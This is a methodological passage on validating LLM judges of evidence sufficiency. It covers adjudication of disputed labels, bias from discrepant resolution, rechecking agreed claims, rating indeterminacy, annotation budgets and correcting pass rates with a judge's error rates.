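If the judge passes a claim and the annotator rejects it, someone has to check the passages to find out which verdict is right. Adjudicating even a sample of claims this way lets the research group count the annotator's mistakes as well as the judge's.

### Three ways to settle a label

Discussion is the method that takes the least work. The annotators who disagreed talk about the item until they agree. This works well for oversights, because someone who has missed a sentence will usually concede once a colleague points to it. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of AI tutors, pairs of annotators talked through their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided the cases they couldn't resolve.

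A team can also send every dispute to a third expert. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of online comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, two annotators labelled each comment, a senior validator settled their disagreements, and a small panel decided the hardest cases. The team kept both original labels alongside the final one. The research group should do the same, because it can't work out anyone's error rate without the original labels.

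The third method is to recheck the item against the evidence and record which passage settles it. Other people can then inspect the reason for the label instead of relying on the adjudicator's seniority.

The choice of adjudicator can change the result. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 834 sections of chatbots' answers to medical questions. On nearly all of them, annotators had disagreed with one another or with a model judge. Medical experts adjudicated each section using their training and experience, and professional fact-checkers did so using published sources. The two groups agreed on 73% of the sections. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both settled, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67%. Adjudicated labels are still human judgments, and some items may have no single right label.

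### How adjudication goes wrong

Adjudicators may defer to someone they think knows better. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of claims from AI-written research reports, similar to the research group's items. In a pilot, second annotators whose speciality differed even slightly from the report's topic often deferred to the main annotator. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. It helps to hide who gave each label and to have people write down their reasons before they talk.

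Seeing the judge's verdict has a similar effect. For *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors labeled 125 chatbot responses as socially biased or not. They then reviewed the responses on which they had differed from the judge, this time seeing its label and reasons, and said whether its label was acceptable. Agreement between their majority vote and the judge rose from 79% to 97%, and kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.91. Hida and colleagues warn against treating the higher figures as an independent measure of agreement.

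Using several adjudicators doesn't solve this problem if they all see the same suggestion. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's suggested themes when the form already had them filled in, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study that infers speakers' characteristics from text, annotators saw the models' answers only after recording their own.

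However, a model's reasons can also help people find evidence they missed. Huang and colleagues mixed claims with known answers into the experts' work. Working alone, the experts labelled only 60.8% of these test claims correctly, even though the reports were in their own fields. They were right on 80.4% after reviewing an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and on 90.9% after two further rounds with stronger agents. In the first round, the expert and the agent disagreed on 63 test claims. The experts ended up right on 51 of them and switched from right to wrong on only 4.

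To get this benefit without favouring the judge, the research group can show the adjudicator both sides' reasons without revealing which came from the judge. Huang and colleagues did this in a separate check on an existing benchmark.

People who adjudicate their own labels have already committed to an answer. About a month after the main study, Huang and colleagues' experts relabelled the ordinary claims with the agents' verdicts visible, and 92.7% of the new labels matched the old ones. The experts mostly stood by their labels, but they could have been wrong both times.

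Several of these problems occurred together in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, by Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026). Two of the authors rechecked news summaries on which the original human label and two AI models did not all agree. They could see the models' verdicts and reasons. They tried to settle their own disagreements by discussion, and if that failed, they took a majority vote of five labels, two of which came from the models they were testing. With the new labels, the accuracy of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose by 8.5 points on one of the two benchmarks. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but this procedure can't show how much of the gain came from correcting them.

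### RuVerBench

RuVerBench, the collection by Peng and colleagues, is a more careful example. Of its 2,458 items, 1,615 come from research reports and 843 from coding sessions. Peng and colleagues tested four professional annotation teams for the reports and five for the coding sessions, and hired the most accurate team for each. The hired annotators and the separate internal group worked without seeing each other's labels or any judge's verdict. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.81, and Peng and colleagues settled the disagreements by going back to the task, the output and the wording of the criterion.

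Both groups followed the same written rules about how much evidence was enough:

- An output meets a criterion only if it contains positive evidence of doing so. The absence of an obvious violation isn't enough.
- Paraphrases count, but a passage on the right topic fails if it lacks a required number, qualifier, comparison or step.
- If a criterion has several mandatory conditions, the output must meet all of them.
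- A plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it. Annotators had to check the action and its result.
- Annotators may not add requirements of their own, and they should flag an ambiguous item instead of guessing.

Because Peng and colleagues had already removed the ambiguous criteria, their results describe how people and judges perform on clear ones. Both would probably do worse on vaguer criteria.

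With the adjudicated labels as the reference, they could score the two human groups in the same way as the 18 judges:

| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |

In both columns, the best judge falls between the two human groups. If Peng and colleagues had used only the internal group's labels for the coding sessions, their reference would have been less accurate than the judge they were testing, and they would have counted some of the group's mistakes as the judge's. On a set with equal numbers of met and unmet criteria, a judge with an error rate of 10.6% and annotators with an error rate of 13.8% would disagree on about 21% of items if their mistakes were unrelated. Measured against those annotators' labels, the judge would appear to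 make about twice as many errors as it did.

The research team both supplied the internal group and settled the disputes, but it doesn't seem to have favoured that group's labels. The final labels match the hired annotators' more closely, especially for coding.

The human scores have one advantage over the judges' scores because the final labels never contradict both human groups at once. Peng and colleagues left agreed labels unchanged, and with only two possible labels, the final label on a disputed item always matches one group's. If both groups misread an item, each gets credit for it, and a judge that read it correctly loses a point. Nobody knows how many such items RuVerBench contains.

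They also found two main kinds of mistake by the judges. Judges accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or added requirements the criterion didn't contain, such as specific wording. The written rules forbid both. The same judge can be too strict on one type of work and too lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory on coding sessions, but tended to accept partial reasoning and near matches on research reports.

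The judges often made different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. If overlap means the share of items that both judges got wrong out of those that at least one got wrong, chance alone would produce only about 4% and 7% at these error rates. Errors in the reference labels could explain part of the difference, since judges that read an item correctly will all appear wrong if both human groups misread it.

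Peng and colleagues value their 500 hours of labelling at about $24,500, using a US rate for skilled annotation. The research group can't afford that much labelling, so it adjudicates part of its existing audit.

### Settling the 16 disputes

The judge and the first annotator disagreed on 16 of the 200 audited claims. A third expert now rechecks these claims against the passages, without knowing who gave which label:

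| | Only the judge passed it | Only the annotator passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Annotator wrong | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | 10 | 6 | 16 |

In a vote that included the second annotator's labels, only 5 of the 16 would have counted as judge errors. The expert went back to the evidence and overturned at least two of the majority's decisions.

The expert's rulings put the judge's error rate at 7 of the 200 claims, or 3.5%, less than half the original 8%, but only if all 184 agreed labels are correct. Adjudicating only the disputed claims also cannot raise the apparent error rate, because the expert either confirms one of the judge's 16 apparent errors or finds that the annotator was wrong. An adjudicator who tossed a coin for each disputed claim would have cut the rate to about 4%.

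Medical researchers call this procedure *discrepant resolution*. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises test makers not to use the results to estimate accuracy. In the FDA's example, a new test and an existing one agree about 211 of 220 people. A definitive test then shows that the new test was right about 8 of the other 9. Correcting only those results raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the new test seems to miss 1 of 46 people with the condition. In fact, both tests are wrong about 7 of the people on whom they agree, and the new test misses 7 of 51 people with the condition.

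A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, likewise says that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Some researchers now retest disputed samples without changing the original results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 disputed results. The study kept all the original results, partly because the third test had covered only the disputed samples.

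AI researchers still use the method to rescore their systems. Huang and colleagues' fact-checking agent disagreed with the labels on 29 of 188 claims from SciFact, an existing benchmark. They rechecked only those 29 and raised the agent's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of the labels may have been wrong, but rechecking only the disagreements could not have lowered the score.

RuVerBench also leaves shared errors uncorrected, but it doesn't favour the judges in this way. Peng and colleagues adjudicated disagreements between two groups of people, and didn't use the judges' verdicts to decide which items to recheck.

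### Rechecking agreed claims

To count the errors that the judge and the annotator share, someone has to recheck claims on which they agreed. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires a definitive test of at least some of the agreed cases. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that it is enough to recheck a random sample from each cell of the two-by-two table and scale up the results. In their invented example, a test with an apparent sensitivity of 90% has a true sensitivity of about 96%. Their design needs 800 definitive tests to reach a precision that would otherwise take 1,450.

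The research group draws 40 of its 184 agreed claims at random and mixes them with the 16 disputed ones, so that the expert can't tell which are which. The expert finds that the judge and the annotator both wrongly passed 2 of the 40. Scaled up to all 184, this gives

shared errors ≈ 184 × 2/40 = 9.2

judge's error rate ≈ (7 + 9.2) / 200 = 8.1%

annotator's error rate ≈ (9 + 9.2) / 200 = 9.1%

To estimate the true pass rate, the group starts with the 130 claims that both raters passed and subtracts the 9.2 that they should have rejected. It then adds the 5 claims that only the judge rightly passed and the 2 that only the annotator rightly passed:

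true pass rate ≈ (130 − 9.2 + 5 + 2) / 200 = 63.9%

The three ways of scoring the same audit give different pictures of the judge:

| | Annotator assumed correct | 16 disputes adjudicated | 40 agreed claims also rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with sufficient evidence | 68% | 68.5% | 64% |
| Judge's error rate | 8% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Annotator's error rate | 0% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 96% | 99% | 98% |
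| Judge's specificity | 84% | 92% | 80% |

The judge's estimated error rate is back to about 8%, but only by coincidence, because the judge shares about half of the annotator's mistakes. In the original audit, the judge appeared to wrongly pass 10 claims and wrongly reject 6. The new estimates are about 14 and 2, so the judge is more lenient than it first appeared and misses about one in five unsupported claims. The audit couldn't reveal this because the annotator was also too lenient.

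The recheck also casts doubt on the 2% error rate that the group got by comparing three raters, because that figure assumed the raters made mistakes independently. If the judge and the annotator were independently wrong on 8% and 9% of claims, they would both be wrong on only one or two of the 200 claims. The expert has already found two such claims among the 40 rechecked.

### How much 40 claims can show

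Two errors in 40 claims is very little evidence, and the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of shared errors runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, or about 3 to 30 of the 184 agreed claims. If all the shared errors were claims that the judge and the annotator wrongly passed, the judge's error rate could be from 5% to 19%, and the true pass rate from 53% to 67%. These ranges don't include the chance variation in the other counts. Even if the expert had found no errors in the 40 claims, the group couldn't have ruled out about 13 errors among the 184.

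Small checks of this kind are common. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two annotators checked 50 of an AI system's decisions about whether the official answers to cybersecurity questions were right. After adjudication, they confirmed 46 (92%, with an interval from 81% to 97%).

Published rechecks suggest that the rate of shared errors varies too much between tasks for the group to assume a figure. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments without seeing the original labels. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the original annotators' unanimous labels and 71.8% of the labels on which they had split. There were about twice as many unanimous labels as split ones, so the unanimous labels still accounted for 3 of the 14 disagreements with the expert.

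Shared errors were much more common on Huang and colleagues' test claims. In the first round, the expert and the agent agreed on 80 claims, and both were wrong on 16. Reviewing the agent's reasons corrected none of the 16, because only disagreements prompted a second look. Most of the test claims contained errors the researchers had planted to resemble real ones, so shared errors may be less common on ordinary claims.

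The medical answers that Cecil and Freedman studied are a more extreme case. The original annotators agreed on errors in only six sections. GPT-5's precision against the agreed labels alone was 2%, so almost none of the sections it flagged counted as errors. Its precision rose to 90% after medical experts adjudicated, which showed that it was a useful error detector.

The 90% figure probably overstates GPT-5's performance. The experts saw its comments, and some of the errors they accepted, such as missing information, fell outside the original annotators' instructions. GPT-5's flags also largely determined which agreed sections the experts rechecked, so most errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators had missed went undetected.

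The research group's second annotator disagreed with the other two raters on 19 of the 184 claims on which those two agreed. These 19 are good places to look for errors, but because they were chosen as suspicious, their error rate can't be used as the rate for the rest. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a filter that flagged questions on which AI models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. An automated check of 998 flagged questions found the official answer wrong in 238, or 23.8%, and the paper notes that this is not the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole. If the group adjudicates all 19 suspicious claims, it still needs a random sample of the other 165. It should estimate the number of errors in each set separately and add the two.

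## When careful people disagree about sufficiency

The expert who rechecked the research group's disputed claims had to call one rater wrong each time, which isn't always fair. Suppose a report claims that "the new data filter cut the model's error rate", based on a single training run in which the rate fell from 6% to 5%. One rater accepts this evidence, while another rejects it because error rates vary from run to run and the report describes only one run. Both have read the passage correctly, and which of them is called wrong might depend on the expert.

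Raters disagree about sufficiency because someone has made a mistake, because the criterion is unclear, or because they reasonably demand different amounts of evidence. Each cause calls for a different response.

### Mistakes, unclear criteria and different thresholds

A mistake is a label that the rater would withdraw after another look. *VERISCORE* (2024), which checks the facts in long model-written answers, examined nine claims on which its annotators had not fully agreed. Some disputes arose because an annotator misread a name or overlooked a link between the evidence and the claim, and others because the claims were long and complicated. Mistakes also occur on short tasks. For *AmbiFC* (2021), crowdworkers judged whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted a claim. The researchers reviewed about 12,500 pieces of this work and found that 3.2% broke the guidelines.

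A criterion is unclear if it leaves open a question that the item raises. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to infer what its writer meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. The research group's criterion is vague because it doesn't define "sufficient", and it is also ambiguous if annotators can't tell whether to take the passages at face value.

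Raters can also differ in strictness, and some instructions leave room for this. Annotators for *FEVER* (2018) had to ask whether the chosen sentences gave them "strong reason to believe" a claim, and those for *AmbiFC* marked sentences that were enough to persuade them. Two annotators can follow such instructions faithfully and still disagree because one is harder to persuade.

It can be hard to tell an unclear criterion from a difference in thresholds. In one case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which covers Thai bar-exam essays, three examiners and three model judges agreed on which citation the candidate had left out. They disagreed on the mark because the regulations don't cover an answer with that gap. On all three contested marks for the question, one examiner was strict, two were lenient and the models fell in between. Both human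 readings fit the regulations, though one would be wrong if the exam board wrote a rule for such answers. Until then, the model judges' measured agreement depends on whose reading the researchers treat as correct.

### How to tell them apart

Asking raters for their reasons is a good way to find mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, explained each label, and reviewed the explanations in a second round. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation. Otherwise it was valid, so an item could have two conflicting valid labels.

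When annotators withdraw one of their own labels, it was almost certainly a mistake, but they may also keep mistaken labels because people can repeat the same error, as they can when relabelling.

The pattern of disagreements is also evidence of their cause. Careless mistakes tend to be scattered. An unanswered question leads raters to disagree repeatedly on one kind of item, while a difference in thresholds makes one rater stricter across many kinds.

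*A Judge Should Know What Changed* describes a disagreement about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim, a question the annotators' instructions had never addressed. Three annotators judged whether edited sentences claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers had meant some edits to be harmless padding, but a model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46, most annotators said the claim had changed in 67% of the padded sentences. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, that share fell to 11%, but agreement did not improve. One annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim, and said so for 32 of 46 sentences, compared with 3 for the other two. This annotator agreed with the others on 88% of the main batch, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

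| Source of disagreement | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The rater withdraws the label after rereading | Correct the label and keep the original on record |
| Unclear criterion | Raters split on one kind of item and cite different rules | Write the missing rule and relabel the affected items |
| Different thresholds | One rater is consistently stricter, and both stand by their reasons | Choose a threshold openly, or report more than one |

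When fact-checkers disagree about whether evidence is sufficient, they can look for more. Annotators for *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims, often disagreed over whether to choose a definite verdict or "not enough evidence". Its guidelines told the person resolving the dispute to try to add evidence until a new reader could reach a clear verdict. The research group can't do this, because it is judging the evidence a report gives. But its annotators, like those for *AVeriTeC*, may disagree because one relied on something missing from the recorded evidence. Asking each annotator to point to the passage that decided their label would expose this.

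People should test any rewritten criterion, because a clearer rule can lead all the judges to the same reading even when people intended a different one. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model edited, without using human labels, the parts of rubrics on which five judges most often disagreed. The judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

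Putting a number in the criterion may not reduce disagreement. The two judges in *Autorubric* disagreed on 11 of 30 verdicts (37%) about criteria with quantitative requirements, compared with 21.5% of verdicts overall. The sample is small, but a rule such as "at least three experiments" still leaves raters to decide what counts as a separate experiment.

### When both labels are reasonable

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study *rating indeterminacy*, which occurs when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one label. Most audits use *forced choice*, in which each rater must pick one label. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every reasonable label.

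Forced choice can make two very different claims look the same. Suppose 100 people judge each of the claims below, and those who would accept either label split evenly when they have to choose:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "sufficient" is reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Only "insufficient" is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Either label is reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| **Forced to choose: "sufficient"** | **60** | **60** |
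| **Forced to choose: "insufficient"** | **40** | **40** |

People flatly disagree about claim 1, whereas nobody would object to passing claim 2. The forced choices can't reveal this. If *p* is the share who accept only "sufficient", *b* the share who accept either label, and *f* the chance that someone in the second group picks "sufficient", then

share choosing "sufficient" = *p* + *f* · *b*

This is one equation with three unknowns. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can't be recovered from forced choices in such cases, even if the raters make no mistakes. The sets can be recovered if the raters have a separate option for "either label is reasonable".

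The lost information can change which judge looks best. Suppose that 120 of the research group's 200 audited claims clearly have enough evidence, 40 clearly don't, and the annotator would accept either label for the other 40. When forced to choose, this cautious annotator rejects 36 of those 40. The group compares two judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear claims labelled correctly | 160 of 160 | 150 of 160 |
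| Borderline claims passed | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| **Agreement with the forced choices** | 82% | 93% |
| **Verdicts the annotator considers reasonable** | 100% | 95% |

Judge B has higher ordinary agreement with the annotator because it is similarly cautious, although it is the only judge that gets clear claims wrong. Judge A passes 80% of the claims, while the annotator passes 62% when forced to choose, so the group would have to adjust judge A if it wanted to apply the annotator's threshold. Response sets help to separate a judge's misreadings from its strictness, but they don't determine where the threshold should be.

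Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

The earlier version shows one such reversal in detail. Five models judged whether online comments were toxic, and the researchers compared their judgments with existing human labels. One of the human answers combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so some people who chose it might also have accepted "toxic". Nobody had asked them, so the researchers tried different values for the share who would have. For each value, they scored how consistently each judge would match people's decisions about which comments to block. At zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 and Mistral Small 0.06, but at 30%, Mistral Small scored 0.84 and Claude 0.55. Someone choosing a judge by ordinary agreement with the labels would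 have picked Claude in both cases.

The reversal depends on an assumed share of 30%. As evidence that this is plausible, the researchers cite the corresponding shares for Claude (32%) and Mistral Small (44%). However, the shares for the other three models were 4% to 11%, and none of these figures measures what the human raters thought.

The researchers also ran simulations, which suggest an easy improvement for teams with few annotators. One rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced choices if the rater had an option for every reasonable answer. When choosing a judge, the rater's mistakes usually mattered less than the effects of forcing a single answer, because a mistaken human label affects the comparison with every judge. But mistakes substantially distorted estimates of how common a property was, such as the group's 70% pass rate.

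### Two panels that measured different things

Differences in strictness don't explain every disagreement between groups of raters. In the two-panel study mentioned earlier, Narayanan compared the same judge with three experts and five crowdworkers. Both panels had rated 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had written about 100 news articles. The table gives correlations for the largest judge, Qwen2.5 32B:

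| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Factual consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The two panels' ratings were almost unrelated on factual consistency, the quality closest to sufficiency. Each crowdworker's ratings could be predicted fairly well from the others', so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. For coherence, the reliability of the panel averages was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. A team that had only the crowdworkers' ratings would have found them reliable, and a judge compared against them would have seemed useless.

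A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tested six sizes of the model, the largest 64 times as large as the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at or below 0.05.

The crowdworkers seem to have responded to something different than the experts did. Merely being stricter, by taking one point off every score, would not have changed the correlation between the panels. Which article a summary covered explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, but which system wrote it explained no more than chance would. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%. By contrast, Narayanan reports that demographic groups who rated the safety of chatbot responses in another collection, DICES, flagged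 similar items but used different thresholds.

The study can't show why the panels differed or which was right. It covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. The panels followed different procedures, since only the experts had a second round of rating. It is also unclear how common such gaps are, because this dataset was the only one of the 13 collections Narayanan examined that allowed the comparison for individual items.

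So the research group's two annotators could agree and still be judging something other than sufficiency, such as whether a claim sounds plausible. The group should report who the annotators were and what they knew about the subject. It also needs to test what the judge's verdicts depend on.

### Changing the claim to test the judge

One such test keeps the evidence fixed and changes the claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* applied it to seven judges. Some edits, such as reordering a sentence, should leave the verdict alone. Others make the claim go beyond its evidence, so the verdict should change. The researchers measured

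invariance = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of real changes after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both. One that calls everything sufficient has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity.

The real changes either broadened a claim's *scope*, for example from "in this river basin" to "in all basins", or increased its *strength*, for example from "may improve" to "substantially improves". Three people judged every pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited. The researchers kept a real change only if a majority saw it as intended, which left 246 of 288.

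On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of real ones. Sensitivity was 38.3% for scope changes and 26.2% for strength changes, and all seven judges detected scope changes more often. They detected stronger quantifiers, such as "all" in place of "some", 44.5% of the time, but the removal of a hedge only 21% of the time. But they detected the removal of a condition more often than two of the four kinds of scope change. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%, and stronger models may do better.

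This test is especially useful when people disagree about the threshold. If *C′* is a stronger version of claim *C*, the same evidence can't support it better:

support(*E*, *C′*) ≤ support(*E*, *C*)

Suppose "the filter cut the error rate in this model" is edited to "the filter cut the error rate in every model", and the evidence stays the same. A judge that rejects the original claim but passes the edited one is inconsistent at any threshold, because the edited claim implies the original. A judge that passes both isn't necessarily wrong, since strong evidence may be enough for both. To measure how sensitive the judge is to such edits, the group needs people to confirm that the evidence is enough for the original claim but not for the edited one.

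### One label or several

Adjudication gives each item one label, which is useful for several reasons. A filter must accept or reject each claim, and a comparison of two AI agents is unfair if they face different standards. Many disagreements also come from mistakes, which a team would preserve if it treated every label as a legitimate point of view.

The argument against using a single label is that it can make a contested decision look like a fact. After a majority vote, a claim passed by all five people and a claim passed by only three of them are both labeled "sufficient". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that the meanings of many rubric terms vary across legitimate viewpoints, and that even a detailed rubric leaves borderline cases for the model to settle. A judge may apply the same interpretation to thousands of these cases, even though no one chose it.

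The argument for a single standard is strong when someone has to act on the verdict, but it doesn't justify discarding the original labels. Without them, nobody could later apply a different threshold or discover that two kinds of annotators had disagreed.

The simplest safeguard is to publish every annotator's labels, each with an anonymous identifier for the person and their panel. Narayanan's review shows the problems with partial releases. ChaosNLI reports how many people chose each label but doesn't link labels to individual annotators, so nobody can compare groups of annotators. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most, out of up to five, which makes the ratings look more reliable than they were.

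The group can also report its results under two written standards. A claim might meet the lenient standard if the evidence makes it more likely than not, and the strict standard if a sceptical colleague would accept it on this evidence alone. Annotators can apply both standards after one reading. Any claim that passes the strict standard should also pass the lenient one, so if an annotator marks a claim as passing only the strict standard, at least one of the two labels is wrong.

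Suppose the 2,000 claims came equally from two AI agents, and the judge gave these pass rates:

| | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 66% | 74% |
| Agent B | 58% | 82% |
| **All claims** | **62%** | **78%** |

Agent A is better at providing firm evidence, while agent B more often provides at least some evidence. If the group had used only one standard, it would have picked a winner without learning that the result depended on the standard. The group would need to audit the judge under both standards, because a judge that applies one accurately may misapply the other.

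## Dividing a limited labelling budget and correcting the judge's results

The second annotator spent 20 hours on claims that the first had already labelled, and could have labelled 200 new claims in the same time. Any team with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling each item more times and labelling more items.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study a common use of a fixed labelling budget, which is finding out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate when some labels are wrong. A judge that answers "sufficient" or "insufficient" is a binary classifier because it sorts items into two classes. A team can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take a majority vote on each. Dorner and Hardt prove that, under their theorem's assumptions and with a large enough budget, labelling each item once gives the better chance of picking the more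 accurate classifier.

### Why single labels can win

Suppose each label is right with probability *q*, and one judge is more accurate than the other by *ε*. Wrong labels hide part of the difference, so the gap the team sees is on average only (2*q* − 1)*ε*. A majority vote of three labels is more accurate than one label, and it enlarges the visible gap by a factor of

1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

which is never more than 1.5. If the team labels three times as many items instead, random noise in the gap shrinks by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The extra items therefore help more than the cleaner labels, whatever the value of *q*.

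This comparison gives the intuition but isn't a full proof. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets with Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the chance of an unlikely average falls as a sample grows. For small budgets, they calculate the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and find that single labels are consistently best.

For example, suppose the research group can collect 300 labels to choose between two judges that are 85% and 90% accurate, and people label 90% of claims correctly. If all the mistakes are unrelated, the group will identify the better judge about 92% of the time by labelling 300 claims once each, and about 82% of the time by labelling 100 claims three times each. It could also collect two labels per claim and a third only when the first two differ, which Dorner and Hardt mention but don't analyse. The 300 labels would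 then cover about 138 claims, and the group would identify the better judge about 86% of the time, still less often than with single labels.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each label comes from a person drawn afresh, at random, from a large pool.
- On every item, a random member of the pool is more likely to be right than wrong. The "right" label is the one that most of the pool would choose, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as one.
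- The labels don't favour the worse classifier. They might if a team had trained that classifier on part of the test set and it had learned the labels' mistakes.
- Majority voting doesn't improve the labels much more on items that only the better classifier gets right than on items that only the worse one does.
- Unlabelled items cost almost nothing.

The research group satisfies the last assumption, since it already has 2,000 claims. But it breaks the first if the same annotator provides all 300 labels. Collecting one label per item doesn't require the same person to label every item. If one person does, a judge that shares that person's mistakes can score higher than a more accurate judge, however many claims are labelled.

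The group could instead divide the 300 claims at random among three annotators. Each claim would still have one label, but one person's habits would affect only a third of the labels. However, no two annotators would label the same claim, so the group could compare only their pass rates. Two annotators who each passed 68% of their claims might still disagree about a third of the claims if they labelled the same set.

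Dorner and Hardt advise teams to start by collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, use the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators, and only then switch to single labels. They make an exception for teams that care more about a classifier's exact accuracy than about which classifier is better. The research group is one of these teams, because it wants to know what share of its claims have enough evidence.

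### How many claims should two people share?

According to SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a study with that title, teams made the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time when pairs of annotators had both labelled only 5% of the items. They picked the wrong judge 65% of the time when choosing the best of ten. The summary recommends about 25% overlap for judges that aren't close to the pass mark. It adds that choosing the shared items from informative groups, instead of at random, can halve the number of good judges that teams reject.

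These figures are provisional, because the summary gives neither the number of items nor the definition of a wrong decision. The number of shared items matters more than the percentage. In an audit of 200 claims, 5% overlap is ten claims. If two annotators would agree on 85% of all claims, there is a 20% chance that they agree on all ten and an 18% chance that they agree on seven or fewer, so the group could easily conclude that its criterion was perfectly clear or seriously flawed. With 25% overlap, or 50 claims, it would know their agreement rate to within about ten percentage points. In a collection of 10,000 items, 5% overlap would give it 500 shared items. Alnasser and colleagues had 100 shared responses, which was 31% overlap.

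### Three ways to spend 300 labels

The table compares three designs the research group could use if it started its audit again with 300 labels, or about 30 hours of work. The comparison assumes the rates found earlier: 92% agreement between the judge and a person, 84% specificity against that person's labels, and 85% agreement between two people. The first two intervals use one label per claim.

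| | 300 claims once | 200 claims, 100 of them twice | 100 claims three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the judge's agreement with a person | 88% to 95% | 87% to 95% | 85% to 96% |
| 95% interval for the judge's specificity | 76% to 90% | 74% to 91% | 68% to 93% |
| 95% interval for agreement between two people | Unknown | 77% to 91% | 79% to 90% |
| Claims with a majority label | 0 | 0 | 100 |

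The first design is best for choosing between judges, provided that several people share the labelling and the group has already tested its criterion.

The third is the smallest that suits the Alternative Annotator Test when people label different items. Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items for that test, with three labels on each item. Judges that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. But only about 32 of 100 claims would have insufficient evidence, which is too few to measure precisely how often the judge misses such claims.

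The second design suits the group best. It measures the judge almost as precisely as the first, and it also shows whether two people can apply the criterion consistently. Some of the budget still has to go to adjudication.

### Correcting the pass rate with the judge's error rates

The group can also use its labels to correct the headline figure of 70%. In 1978, the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same formula works for a judge:

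true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

It is the earlier equation for the judge's pass rate, solved for the true share of sufficient claims. The numerator removes the passes the judge would give if no claim had enough evidence, and dividing by the denominator, Youden's *J*, undoes the shrinking of real differences.

With the first annotator's labels as the reference, the judge's sensitivity is 0.956 and its specificity 0.844, so

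(0.70 + 0.844 − 1) / (0.956 + 0.844 − 1) = 0.68

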